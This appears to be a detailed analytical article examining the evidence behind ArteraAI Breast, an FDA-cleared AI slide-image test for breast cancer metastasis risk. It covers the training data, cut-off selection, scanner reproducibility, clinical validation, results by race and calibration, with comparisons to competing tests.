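The researchers concluded that the model had found "novel image features" beyond grade. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the model measures the same abnormality as grade, on a finer scale. Grade sorts a continuous range of abnormality into three levels, so some grade 2 tumours are nearly grade 1 and others are nearly grade 3. A finer measure would separate these patients without using any new features. Either way, the images provide information that the pathologist's grade does not. However, the test patients came from the same two trials as the development patients, which is an easier test than using slides from unfamiliar hospitals.

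### The patients behind the model

Artera developed the cleared version with data from six randomised trials in Germany, Austria and the United States. It trained the model on four of them and added the other two, both American, to set the cut-off between low and high risk. The patient counts below include everyone with a usable slide image.

| Trial | Enrolment | Patients with images | Specimen | No affected nodes | Race recorded | Role |
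|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2012–2019 | 4,475 | Biopsy | 71.5% | No | Training |
| PlanB | 2009–2017 | 2,872 | Resection | 61.9% | No | Training |
| NSABP B-34 | 2001–2004 | 2,485 | Resection | 76.9% | Yes | Training |
| ABCSG-6 | 1990–1996 | 1,144 | Resection | 62.2% | No | Training |
| NSABP B-14 | 1981–1988 | 3,830 | Resection | 99.5% | Yes | Cut-off |
| NSABP B-39 | 2005–2013 | 1,747 | Resection | 85.5% | Yes | Cut-off |

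The trials had 16,553 such patients, and Artera used 11,935 of them. According to the FDA, the company may have left out the others because it did not know whether their cancer had spread, because they had the wrong type of breast cancer, or because the software failed to produce a score. The four training trials supplied 8,549 patients, B-14 supplied 2,188 and B-39 supplied 1,198. These add up to 11,935, so the 946 patients that Artera held back from training and later used for the cut-off appear to be among the 8,549.

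Cancer spread to distant organs in 997 of the 11,935 patients, or about one in twelve. The number of these cases limits what the model can learn about metastasis more than the total number of patients does. The training data for the FDA-authorised prostate software included a similar number of metastases, 1,133.

Old trials are useful because their patients have had time to relapse. Women joined ABCSG-6 in the 1990s, whereas ADAPT enrolled until 2019, so many of its patients can't yet have ten years of follow-up. But patients in the older trials had older treatments and less complete testing. B-14 enrolled its patients before laboratories routinely tested for HER2. Artera excluded only patients with confirmed HER2-positive cancer, so some undetected cases probably remain in the data.

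The biopsies in ADAPT are another mismatch with the cleared use, which is analysing slides from operations. ADAPT supplied 41% of the patients with images in the four training trials. A biopsy gives a few thin cores of tissue, while a slide from an operation can show a broad section of the tumour, including its edge. Training on both may have made the model more adaptable, but it also means that only part of the training set was the kind of slide the model now analyses.

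About 500 patients with images in the training trials had four or more affected nodes, so they are outside the group the test is cleared for. Including them makes some sense because cancers like theirs often spread, and their images help show what such cancers look like.

The gaps in the race data are harder to justify. ADAPT, PlanB and ABCSG-6 have no race data for any of their 8,491 patients. The other three trials recorded 432 Black patients, but only 169 of them, all in B-34, were in a trial that Artera used for training. The European trials may have included other Black patients, but nobody can check whether the model learned equally well from them. Evidence that the score works for Black patients has to come almost entirely from studies done after the model was finished.

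### Where the cut-off came from

After choosing its final model, Artera set the cutoff score between low and high risk. It used the 946 held-back patients and those from the B-14 and B-39 trials, 4,332 people in all. Just over half came from B-14, a 1980s trial in which almost no one had cancer in their lymph nodes.

The FDA states that Artera chose the cut-off to balance two aims. Each group had to contain enough patients for later validation studies to detect a difference, and the groups had to make sense to doctors. For a three-group version of the test, the developers looked for the cut-offs at which the groups differed most in average time without metastasis over ten years, within limits set on clinical grounds.

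None of these aims is to set the cut-off at the risk where chemotherapy begins to do more good than harm, although a patient might expect that. The FDA's account doesn't mention Artera working out that level of risk and finding the matching score. A "high risk" result therefore means that the score is above the cut-off Artera chose, and doesn't settle whether a patient just above it should have chemotherapy.

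The choice of data also affects which studies count as independent tests. In AJMC's *AI Model Challenges Genomic Classifiers in Early Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026), Nancy Lin, a breast oncologist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, says that B-14, B-39 and a third trial, ABCSG-8, validated the locked algorithm. This is reasonable for the score, because Artera did not train the model on B-14 or B-39, but not for the risk groups, because Artera chose the cut-off partly for how well it worked in those two trials. Risk groups tend to look better separated in the patients used to choose the cut-off than in new ones. ABCSG-8 and the three-site US study behind the clearance don't have this problem, since neither supplied patients for the model or the cut-off.

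Artera's web page for the laboratory version describes the test as "trained and validated across 9 Phase III randomized breast cancer trials". That total doesn't show how many trials were used for training and how many for validation.

### Three groups or two

The cleared software reports only low or high risk, but some of the research used three groups. In an announcement of conference results, Artera (2025) reported low, intermediate and high groups for the ABCSG-8 trial but only low and high groups for another trial, B-20.

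Neither Artera nor the FDA explains what happened to the intermediate group, but Artera most likely merged it into the high-risk group. The three-group version rated 68% of patients in the development data as low risk, and the two-group version rated 65% as low risk in the FDA's clinical study. If Artera had moved the intermediate patients into the low-risk group instead, that share should have grown. This comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of patients were different.

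If the high-risk group did absorb the intermediate one, "high risk" now also includes people with a better outlook. In ABCSG-8, about 11% of the intermediate group and 23% of the high-risk group had a distant metastasis within ten years. The 23% figure would then overstate the risk for many patients who get a high-risk result from the cleared software.

### What the doctor receives

Scores in the clinical study ranged from 5.9 to 68. The FDA does not give the exact cut-off between the two risk groups, but its tables put it at about 30. The score is not a percentage, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk of metastasis.

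The five-year and ten-year risks on the report come from the clinical study. Artera divided the 1,271 patients into four bands by score, with boundaries at 25, 30 and 50, and calculated how often the cancer had spread in each. If the 58-year-old woman scores 27, her result is low risk, and her figures are the rates for patients who scored between 25 and 30, which were 1.4% at five years and 3.5% at ten. Someone who scores 31 has the same figures as someone who scores 49 because they are in the same band, even though the higher score probably means a higher risk.

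Although the algorithm is locked, a different scan of the same slide can give a slightly different result.

Using observed rates keeps the higher metastasis rates of the 1980s out of the report, because the patients in the clinical study were diagnosed between 2006 and 2019. But since the report's percentages come from that study's results, the study can't show whether they are accurate for other patients. Checking that would require a new group of patients.

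The percentages also depend on treatment. Everyone in the clinical study had endocrine therapy, and at least 292 patients also had chemotherapy, including 196 of the 444 in the high-risk group. The rate for high-risk patients therefore combines the outcomes of those who had chemotherapy and those who didn't. A woman deciding whether to have chemotherapy needs to know her risk without it, which is higher than the figure on her report if chemotherapy helped the patients who had it.

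## Does the software give the same answer twice?

Two scans of the same glass slide never match exactly, so even a locked algorithm can give them different scores. A scanner may focus at a slightly different depth on another day, and other scanner models have different optics and colour processing. If these differences changed the score much, a patient's result would depend on where and when her slide was scanned.

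### The reproducibility study

Artera submitted a study done at three US laboratories. In each one, a single operator scanned slides from the same 50 tumours on a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and a Leica Aperio GT450 DX, once a day on five non-consecutive days. This gave 15 scans of each tumour on each scanner model, or 1,500 in total. About half of the tumours were high risk, compared with about a third in the clinical study. The FDA counts six of the 50 as borderline, meaning they scored close to the cut-off.

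The main measure is the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of a tumour's repeated scores as a percentage of their average. One tumour, sample 25, had an average of 30.4 on the Philips scanner and a standard deviation of 1.27 points, so its coefficient was 1.27 / 30.4, or 4.2%. The standard deviation has two parts, one for differences between days in the same laboratory and one for differences between laboratories. They combine as squares:

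total² = within² + between²

For sample 25, the parts were 0.48 and 1.18 points, so the laboratory mattered more than the day.

Across all 50 tumours, the coefficient ranged from 0.4% to 8.4% on the Philips scanner and from 0.4% to 4.7% on the Leica. The 8.4% came from the tumour with the lowest score, 10.5, so a standard deviation of only 0.9 points produced a high percentage. That tumour was almost 20 points below the cut-off, so rescanning would be unlikely to change its category. The next highest figure on the Philips scanner was 5.0%.

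### Tumours near the cut-off

The category stayed the same in all 15 scans for 47 of the 50 tumours on the Philips scanner and 48 on the Leica. Of the 1,500 scans, 19 gave a different category from the tumour's usual one on that scanner, and all 19 were of tumours with average scores between 30.4 and 33.3.

Sample 25 on the Philips scanner was the least stable. It came out as low risk in 8 of 15 scans and high risk in the other 7. The first laboratory got three low results and two high ones, the second got five low, and the third got five high. The result for a patient with this tumour would have depended on which laboratory scanned her slide and, in the first laboratory, on the day it was scanned.

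Scores just below the cut-off varied less than scores just above it. Tumours averaging 25 to 30 had standard deviations of about 0.6 points or less on both scanners, compared with 0.8 to 1.7 for those averaging 30 to 35. The model's score may be more sensitive to small image changes in the higher range, but the FDA doesn't discuss the difference, and only three tumours per scanner fell in that range. If the pattern is real, rescanning would change a borderline low score less than a borderline high one.

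In all five cases with mixed results, the first laboratory's scans gave different results from one another on both scanner models, while the second laboratory's scans always matched. This suggests that some laboratories scan more consistently than others, but five cases are too few to rule out chance.

### The same tumour on two scanners

The FDA publishes one table for each scanner and does not confirm that the sample numbers refer to the same tumours in both. They very probably do, because the Philips table is sorted by score and the Leica scores follow nearly the same order, with small jumps up and down, as they would if both tables listed the tumours in the same order.

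On that assumption, these are the five tumours that gave mixed results on one scanner or the other:

| Sample | Philips: average score | Philips: high-risk scans | Leica: average score | Leica: high-risk scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 7 of 15 | 33.6 | 15 of 15 |
| 26 | 31.6 | 13 of 15 | 28.3 | 0 of 15 |
| 27 | 33.3 | 14 of 15 | 29.3 | 0 of 15 |
| 28 | 36.1 | 15 of 15 | 31.4 | 12 of 15 |
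| 30 | 39.7 | 15 of 15 | 31.0 | 9 of 15 |

Sample 26 was nearly always high risk on the Philips scanner and always low risk on the Leica. Sample 25 was low risk slightly more often than high risk on the Philips, but always high risk on the Leica. Sample 30 scored almost nine points lower on the Leica than on the Philips, a difference about six times the standard deviation of its scores on either scanner.

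The coefficients of variation don't reflect these differences because each covers a single scanner model, and results can be consistent on one scanner but differ from those on another.

The Philips scanner also tended to give higher scores, by about 1.4 points on average across the 50 tumours. Its average was higher for 39 of them and lower for nine. The software applies the same cut-off to both scanners, so a patient whose score is near 30 is somewhat more likely to get a high-risk result from a laboratory with a Philips machine.

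This won't matter for most patients. A Philips scan and a Leica scan of the same tumour, picked at random, would give the same category about 94% of the time. But if a patient's score moves across 30, her reported ten-year risk also changes from 3.5% to 13.1%, and the FDA's description of the report mentions no margin of error around the score. A doctor who sees a score of 29 or 32 should treat the category as provisional.

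### What stayed the same

The study measured the effect of rescanning, the last step in preparing an image. The FDA describes no test in which a laboratory cut new slices from the tumour, stained them again or preserved the tissue differently. Laboratories do each of these steps differently. The colour of an H&E slide depends on the thickness of the slice, the dyes and how long the tissue sits in them.

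The FDA also reports no test of slide choice for the breast software. It does report one for the prostate software, in the decision summary that Innolitics reproduces. Fifteen men had two or three slides with the same highest grade, and for one of them the software gave different risk categories for different slides. Fifteen men are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and a breast tumour on several large surgical slides could behave differently from a set of prostate biopsies. Still, a similar study of breast tumours would have been easy to run and useful, since the patient's report gives the highest category.

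### How other pathology models respond

Research on other models suggests that staining deserves attention. Many developers now start with a *foundation model*, a large network that has already learned from many slides how to describe tissue, and adapt it to a particular task. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 of these models for sensitivity to non-biological differences, such as the scanner or laboratory procedure, and found shortcomings in all 20.

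One of its measures, the robustness index, starts by finding the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. It then counts two kinds of neighbour:

index = S / (S + D)

S is the number of neighbours with the same class of tissue but from a different hospital, and D is the number with a different class but from the same hospital. An index of 1 would mean that biology always outweighs the hospital, while below 0.5 the hospital has more influence. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

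*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) separates the effects of stain and scanner. It uses a public set of 46 tissue types, which a laboratory stained with 13 versions of H and E and scanned on seven machines. Seven foundation models were tested on matching a small image to its counterpart among 256 candidates. Their accuracy was 75% to 98% when only the scanner differed and 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. Part of that gap arises because the differently stained images show neighbouring slices of tissue, with slightly different cells. Even so, Artera's study probably left out the larger source of variation, staining.

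A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles differences in slide staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) examined a large set of models that detect a DNA-repair defect from slides. Their robustness varied widely and was only weakly related to their performance.

Tests with fixed cut-offs are especially vulnerable to a change of scanner. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared scans of the same slides from different scanners. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning*, the models ranked cases about equally well on each scanner, but their predicted probabilities shifted. A test can therefore keep the same C-index on a new scanner while some patients move across its cut-off.

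In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer images from two scanners, then tested them on images from a third. On one unfamiliar scanner, a network labelled 21% of the cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Adding one constant to every score corrected much of the error. This raised F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cells and false alarms, from 0.725 to 0.762 on average, as much as choosing a new cut-off using the correct answers.

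Developers can also make the models themselves less sensitive. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), extra training raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 without lowering their performance on other tasks.

None of these experiments included ArteraAI Breast, and Artera has not disclosed whether it trained its model to ignore differences in stain and scanner. The training slides came from trials in three countries over almost three decades, which may have exposed the model to a wide range of stains. Researchers could settle the question by cutting several slices from each of 50 tumours, sending them to different laboratories for staining, and comparing the scores.

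### Ataraxis Breast RISK

Ataraxis AI, a competitor, has published a similar study in more detail. Its test, Ataraxis Breast RISK, also combines slide images with clinical facts, and the company runs it in its own laboratory in Florida. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. A value of 1 would mean no measurement noise.

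| What changed | Cases | Intraclass correlation | Same risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, with the same operator | 30 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Operator | 30 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Laboratory and scanner model | 160 | 0.97 | 94.7% |
| Simulated errors in the clinical data | 160 | 0.85 | 90.0% |

The 94.7% is close to the 94% for ArteraAI Breast across its two scanners. The match is partly luck, because Artera deliberately included borderline tumours and the two tests have different cut-offs. But in both tests, results hardly change within one laboratory, about one case in twenty changes category on a different scanner, and the cases that change lie near the cut-off.

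The last row covers errors in the clinical facts, which the FDA's summary of the breast software leaves out. Dantone and colleagues gave each clinical fact about a 10% chance of being wrong, for example by moving the tumour or nodal stage up or down by one, and shifted ages by about a year. One patient in ten then changed category, more than when the laboratory and scanner changed. The researchers point out that the simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since it changed clear-cut receptor results as readily as doubtful ones. ArteraAI Breast uses fewer clinical facts, but the tumour size and nodal status still have to be entered, and a typing error could affect the result more than the choice of scanner.

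Ataraxis's study used one existing slide per patient, so, like Artera's, it did not test whether restaining or using a different slide would change the result.

### Adding new scanners

Many laboratories own neither a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner nor a Leica GT450 DX. Normally, Artera might need a new 510(k) for each scanner it added. It avoids this with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker describes future changes, how it will test them and what results count as a pass. The FDA cleared the plan along with the software, so Artera can make any change that follows the plan without a new application. If a change departs from the plan significantly enough to need a new 510(k), Artera can't legally sell the changed software without one.

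The plan covers only scanners that the FDA has already cleared, and their file formats. For each one, Artera must:

1. add the scanner to the upload page and check that the system reads its image files correctly, converting the format if necessary
2. repeat the validation process it used for the Philips scanner and meet the plan's acceptance criteria
3. show that the update does not affect the existing scanners or other functions
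4. add the scanner to the product's label.

This arrangement is sensible because a new scanner doesn't change the model, and a full review each time would delay access for little benefit. But its value depends on the acceptance criteria, which the FDA has not published. If they require only that a new scanner's scores be consistent across days and laboratories, a scanner whose scores were always three points too low could pass. To catch that, Artera would have to scan the same slides on the new scanner and an existing one, and limit how much the scores may differ.

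Good results with one scanner are also weak evidence that the software will work with another. *UWarp* (2025) scanned 50 breast cancer samples on five machines and ran a model that predicts the response to chemotherapy given before surgery. The model's results agreed much better between some pairs of scanners than others. The software changes listed in Artera's plan do not include a separate cut-off for each scanner, so any new scanner has to work with the current cut-off.

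## How well does it separate low-risk from high-risk patients?

In the clinical study behind the clearance, high-risk patients were about six times as likely as low-risk patients to develop distant metastasis within ten years. The study included 1,271 patients diagnosed between 2006 and 2019. All had received surgery and endocrine therapy, and none had more than three affected lymph nodes. Artera ran the finished software on their stored slides and compared the results with the patients' later outcomes.

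| | Low risk | High risk | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 827 (65%) | 444 (35%) | 1,271 |
| Metastases within 5 years | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| 5-year risk (95% confidence interval) | 0.9% (0.4–1.8%) | 8.7% (6.4–11.8%) | 3.6% (2.7–4.8%) |
| Metastases within 10 years | 15 | 57 | 72 |
| 10-year risk (95% confidence interval) | 2.8% (1.6–4.7%) | 16.6% (12.8–21.5%) | 7.6% (6.0–9.7%) |

The intervals for the two groups are far apart at both times, so chance can't explain the difference. The difference is also bigger than nodal status alone would probably produce, since women with one to three affected nodes in the EBCTCG's pooled trials had only twice the ten-year risk of women with none.

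About five in six high-risk patients reached ten years without a distant metastasis, so a high-risk result does not mean the cancer will spread. Many of these patients had chemotherapy, though, which may have helped.

### Why 15 out of 827 is 2.8%

The reported risk is higher than 15 out of 827 (1.8%) because many patients had not yet been followed for ten years. Someone diagnosed in 2019, for example, had at most seven years of follow-up when Artera applied to the FDA in December 2025. Dividing 15 by 827 would treat these patients as if they had reached year ten free of metastasis, whereas the Kaplan–Meier method counts them only for as long as they were under observation.

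In the first five years this makes little difference. Seven metastases among 827 patients is 0.85%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.9%. Eight more metastases then raised the estimate to 2.8%. The share of patients free of metastasis therefore fell from 99.1% to 97.2%, which means that about 1.9% of those who were free at five years had a metastasis in the next five:

1 − (0.972 / 0.991) ≈ 0.019

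The FDA does not publish how many patients remained under observation each year, so we can only estimate this from rounded figures. Eight patients are 1.9% of about 420, so the second half of the ten-year estimate is based on the equivalent of about 420 people, roughly half of the low-risk group. One more late metastasis would have raised the group's ten-year risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. The same calculation for the high-risk group gives about 220 people, also around half.

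Deaths from other causes also complicate the risk estimates. The median age in the study was 62 and the oldest patient was 94, so some patients must have died of something else. A person who has died of heart disease can no longer develop a metastasis, but if Artera censored her at death, the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that her later risk matched that of the survivors. This makes the estimated risk of metastasis somewhat too high, especially for older patients. *Multimodal artificial intelligence models from baseline histopathology to predict prognosis* tested Artera's early model on the PlanB and ADAPT trials using the Fine–Gray model, which accounts for such deaths. The FDA's summary does not explain how the later study handled them.

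### Metastases in the low-risk group

Of the 72 patients whose cancer spread within ten years, 15 had a low-risk result, or 21%. Incomplete follow-up affects this figure too. If 1,000 similar patients took the test and all were followed for ten years, the study's rates imply that:

- 651 would be low risk, and the cancer would spread in 18 of them
- 349 would be high risk, and the cancer would spread in 58 of them.

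So the low-risk group would have 18 of the 76 metastases, or about 24%, because the group is large even though its rate is low. Any test that puts two thirds of patients in its low-risk group will miss some metastases this way, so a doctor who tells a patient she is low risk should explain that her cancer could still spread.

Ten of the 15 patients had received endocrine therapy alone, three had received chemotherapy, and the other two had other or unknown treatment. Chemotherapy might have prevented some of those ten metastases, but probably not most, since the cancer also spread in the three patients who received it.

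The software also seems to separate patients less well in later years. The low-risk group had 7 of the 45 metastases in the first five years (16%) and 8 of the 27 in the next five (30%). High-risk patients had nearly ten times the risk of low-risk patients in the first five years. Among patients still free of metastasis at year five, those at high risk had between four and five times the risk over the next five.

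The test seems to predict less well after year five. With only 27 late metastases, this could be chance, but a real decline would fit findings that tumour size and grade also become less predictive after year five. Late performance matters because, according to AACR, at least half of recurrences in this disease come more than five years after diagnosis. In Artera's study, the overall risk roughly doubled between year five and year ten, and the report gives no estimate beyond that.

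### The four score bands

These are the results for the four score bands that supply the percentages on a patient's report.

| Score | Patients | Average score | 5-year risk (95% confidence interval) | 10-year risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 463 | 19.8 | 0.4% (0.1–1.7%) | 2.1% (0.9–4.9%) |
| 25 to 30 | 364 | 27.3 | 1.4% (0.6–3.4%) | 3.5% (1.8–6.9%) |
| Above 30 to below 50 | 341 | 41.2 | 6.6% (4.4–9.9%) | 13.1% (9.2–18.6%) |
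| 50 and above | 103 | 55.2 | 15.6% (9.8–24.1%) | 27.7% (19.0–39.3%) |

Risk rises from each band to the next, which is good evidence that the score carries more information than the two categories do. The difference between the two lowest bands is uncertain because their intervals overlap heavily. The difference between the two highest bands is clearer and could matter to a patient, since a 28% risk is a stronger reason to accept harsh treatment than a 13% risk.

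The bands work badly near the cut-off of 30. A woman who scores 29 gets a low-risk result and a reported ten-year risk of 3.5%, while a woman who scores 31 gets a high-risk result and a reported risk of 13.1%, almost four times as much. But 13.1% is the figure for the whole high-risk band, which has an average score of 41, and there is no biological reason for risk to jump at 30.

A rough correction is to assume that risk rises smoothly between the averages of the two middle bands. If each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor, the women's ten-year risks are about 4.1% and 5.0%. If each point adds the same amount, they are about 4.7% and 6.1%. On either assumption, the gap is around one percentage point, compared with nearly ten in the reports.

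Artera could avoid this by using a fitted curve to report a risk for each score. Bands, though, show what happened to real patients without assuming a particular curve.

The FDA's summary gives no C-index or AUC, but the bands allow a rough estimate of how well the score ranks patients. If all 1,271 patients had been followed for ten years, the rates in the table imply about 10, 13, 45 and 29 patients with a metastasis, from the lowest band to the highest, and about 453, 351, 296 and 75 without one. If every patient with a metastasis is paired with every patient without one, the patient with the metastasis is in the higher band in 65% of pairs and in the same band in 22%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.76. That is respectable for a disease in which, as Wu and colleagues note, most existing tools have a C-index below 0.7, but it also means the score would put about one pair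 in four in the wrong order.

### Who was in the study

One site supplied 1,031 of the 1,271 patients (81%), and the other two supplied 186 and 54. The FDA publishes no results by site, but if the cancer spread equally often at all three, the two smaller sites together had only about 14 metastases. The study therefore mostly tested slides prepared at one institution. This is a real weakness, given how much staining affects other pathology models. Two more sites of similar size would have strengthened the evidence more than another thousand patients from the first.

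Most of the patients also had a good outlook before the test. The median tumour was 13 mm across, and 84% of patients had no affected nodes. Among those with a recorded grade, 11% had grade 3 cancer, compared with 30% of patients in ADAPT and 39% in PlanB, the two German trials that supplied much of the training data. The group is reasonably representative of early breast cancer in a US clinic, but it includes few patients whose treatment is hardest to decide. The FDA's summary has no separate results for the 207 patients with N1 disease or the 201 who were under 50. The study included only 11 men.

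The treatment that patients received also complicates the results:

| Treatment | Low risk: metastases / patients | Low risk: 10-year risk | High risk: metastases / patients | High risk: 10-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrine therapy only | 10 / 622 | 2.8% (1.5–5.4%) | 20 / 210 | 12.4% (7.8–19.4%) |
| Any chemotherapy | 3 / 96 | 3.3% (1.1–9.9%) | 28 / 196 | 17.0% (11.9–24.0%) |
| Other or unknown | 2 / 109 | 2.6% (0.6–10.7%) | 9 / 38 | 44.5% (21.3–76.5%) |

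The top row is the most useful for a woman deciding about chemotherapy, because nobody in it is known to have had any. The risk in that row is still more than four times as high in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. However, doctors chose these patients' treatment, and they probably left out chemotherapy when they saw other signs that a patient would do well. So the average risk for all high-risk patients, if given only endocrine therapy, might be higher than 12.4%.

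The same kind of selection explains why high-risk patients who had chemotherapy did no better than those who didn't. Doctors gave chemotherapy to the patients they were most worried about, so the table can't show whether it worked.

Oddly, treatment was unknown for 142 of the 147 patients in the last row and "other" for five, although everyone was supposed to have had endocrine therapy. Presumably the records did not show whether they had received anything else. The 38 high-risk patients among them had a ten-year risk of 44.5%, based on nine metastases and with a very wide confidence interval. The risk may be so high because some of them stopped treatment early or because the sites kept better track of patients who relapsed. Without those 38, the ten-year risk for the whole high-risk group would be about 15% instead of 16.6%. The type of surgery was missing or "other" for 186 patients, exactly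 the number from the second-largest site, which suggests that its records were less complete in general.

### Results by race

Artera's training data included so few Black patients that the clinical study was an important chance to check whether the software works for them. The study included 140 African American patients, and the cancer spread in six of them.

| | Low risk: metastases / patients | Low risk: 10-year risk | High risk: metastases / patients | High risk: 10-year risk |
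|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13 / 718 | 2.8% (1.6–5.1%) | 52 / 351 | 20.1% (15.3–26.3%) |
| African American | 2 / 77 | 3.2% (0.8–12.3%) | 4 / 63 | 6.4% (2.4–16.1%) |
| Other or unknown | 0 / 32 | 0% (0–10.7%) | 1 / 30 | 3.3% (0.5–21.4%) |

For White patients, the high-risk group had seven times the ten-year risk of the low-risk group. For African American patients, it had twice the risk, and the confidence intervals for the two risk groups overlap almost completely. As the FDA points out, high-risk patients in each racial group did worse than average and low-risk patients did better. For African American patients, however, this difference is based on four metastases in one risk group and two in the other, so a couple of different outcomes would have erased it.

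The software rated 45% of African American patients as high risk, compared with 33% of White patients, yet the cancer spread less often in African American patients overall (4.5% against 8.5% at ten years). Four of the 63 high-risk African American patients had metastases, all in the first five years, whereas about nine would have had them at the rate seen in high-risk White patients. The difference could be due to chance or shorter follow-up, or the software may overestimate risk for Black patients, for instance because something about how their tumours look or how their slides were prepared raises the score.

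The study can't distinguish between these explanations. A Black woman who scores 40 will see a ten-year risk of 13.1% on her report, a figure based mostly on White patients. If that figure overstates her risk, she may accept chemotherapy she doesn't need.

Artera's other studies don't fill the gap. In the company's November 2025 announcement, Nadia Harbeck, a Munich breast cancer specialist who helped develop the model, said Artera's conference abstracts "cover a diverse set of patients" (the company listed trials from Germany, Austria and North America). The patients vary in country, age and treatment, but the European trials behind the model have no race data.

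### An independent trial: ABCSG-8

ABCSG-8, an older Austrian trial in postmenopausal women at low to moderate risk, best complements the US study. Artera's academic partners scored slides from 2,109 of its patients, all with oestrogen receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer. None of these women had supplied data for the model or its cut-offs. All had received endocrine therapy without chemotherapy, so the results avoid the mix of treatments that complicates the US study.

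With the three-group version of the test, the ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 5.3% in the low-risk group, 10.9% in the intermediate-risk group and 22.7% in the high-risk group. Intermediate-risk patients developed distant metastases at 2.19 times the rate of low-risk patients (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), and high-risk patients at 4.45 times the low-risk rate (3.19 to 6.19).

Both the score and the risk groups remained associated with metastasis after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour size and nodal status. The score also worked within several smaller groups:

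- women with and without affected nodes
- women with grade 1 and grade 2 tumours
- women with ductal and lobular cancer, the two commonest forms under the microscope
- women with low, medium and high levels of Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells.

The separate result for women with affected nodes is particularly helpful because the FDA's summary doesn't have one. But ABCSG-8 doesn't cover men or premenopausal women, and its published results don't include grade 3 tumours or a breakdown by race.

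The low-risk groups in ABCSG-8 and the US study can fairly be compared, because the two versions of the test seem to use nearly the same cutoff for low risk. In figures published after Artera's announcement, 10.5% of patients in the development data were in the intermediate group and 24.0% were in the high-risk group. The total, 34.5%, is almost the same as the 34.9% that the cleared version rated as high risk in the US study, which strengthens the case that Artera merged the intermediate and high-risk groups.

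### Are the percentages right?

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a test is well calibrated, the cancer will spread in about 13 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 13%.

The US study can't test this for ArteraAI Breast, because it supplied the percentages on the report.

A competitor has tested calibration in new patients. An abstract in the San Antonio Breast Cancer Symposium's *Poster Spotlight 14* (2026) describes Polaris Breast, a test from the German company StratifAI that also combines slide images with clinical facts. The developers fixed the model, its cut-off and its predicted risks before they looked at the outcomes of 689 Greek patients, all of whom had received chemotherapy. They then compared predicted and observed ten-year risks of distant recurrence:

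| Group | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| High risk | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| All | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The agreement is close, but it is averaged over two broad groups with 61 events in total, so errors for particular kinds of patient could go unnoticed. Even so, it answers a question that is still open for ArteraAI Breast.

For Artera's test, the nearest substitute is to compare low-risk groups across studies. Their ten-year risk was 2.8% in the US study, 4.5% in the pooled development trials and 5.3% in ABCSG-8. Chemotherapy doesn't explain why the US figure is lowest, because low-risk US patients who had only endocrine therapy also had a 2.8% risk. Better endocrine drugs, earlier detection and differences in who took part are more likely reasons. Chance may also have contributed, as the confidence interval for the US patients who had only endocrine therapy extends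 to 5.4%, just above the ABCSG-8 figure.

The ranking of patients by risk therefore seems to carry over to new groups better than the percentages do. A US patient treated today probably resembles the US study patients more than the Austrian ones, so there is reason to prefer Artera's current figures to those from old trials. Doctors in other countries, or at hospitals whose patients have larger tumours, have less reason to trust Artera's figures. For a patient told 3.5%, the difference between that and 6% might not change the decision, but an error of the same proportion might matter to a patient told 13.1%.

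### What the images add

The FDA's summary doesn't compare the software with a forecast based only on age, tumour size and nodal status, though Artera had all three for nearly everyone in the study.

Artera and its partners compared the full software with a clinical model in two American trials, B-14 and B-39, which they later used to help set the cut-off. They built the clinical model from age, tumour size and nodal stage, and measured how well each identified patients with a metastasis by ten years. The Polaris Breast abstract includes a similar comparison, with a version of that test trained without slides.

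| Test and patients | AUC, clinical facts alone | AUC, with images |
|---|---|---|
| Artera, B-14 | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) |
| Artera, B-39 | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) | 0.72 (0.59–0.82) |
| Polaris Breast, Greek patients | 0.66 (0.58–0.74) | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) |

In B-14, adding images raised the AUC by 0.06. The gain in B-39 was half as large, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that there may have been no gain. Results from two companies' models both suggest that images help separate low-risk from high-risk patients, but only modestly.

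B-39 is more relevant to the US study than B-14 is, because its patients were so similar. About 85% of patients in both B-39 and the US study had clear nodes, and the median tumour was 12 mm in B-39 and 13 mm in the US study. In B-14, almost nobody had affected nodes, so the clinical model had little information beyond age and tumour size. If clinical facts alone can reach an AUC of about 0.69 in patients like those in the US study, they probably account for much of the sixfold difference between its risk groups.

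The clinical model also left out grade, which every pathologist records. This was unavoidable in B-14, which has no grade data, but B-39 has it for nearly all patients. Adding grade would probably have improved the clinical model and narrowed the gap, especially if the images partly measure the same abnormality that grade does. Doctors choose between the software and everything else in the pathology report, not just the three facts in the clinical model.

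Other results support the value of the images. In ABCSG-8, the image component of the score was associated with metastasis both on its own and after adjustment for age, tumour size and nodal status (p < 0.001 for both). The full score also worked in grade 1 and grade 2 tumours separately, so it can't simply be reproducing the pathologist's grade.

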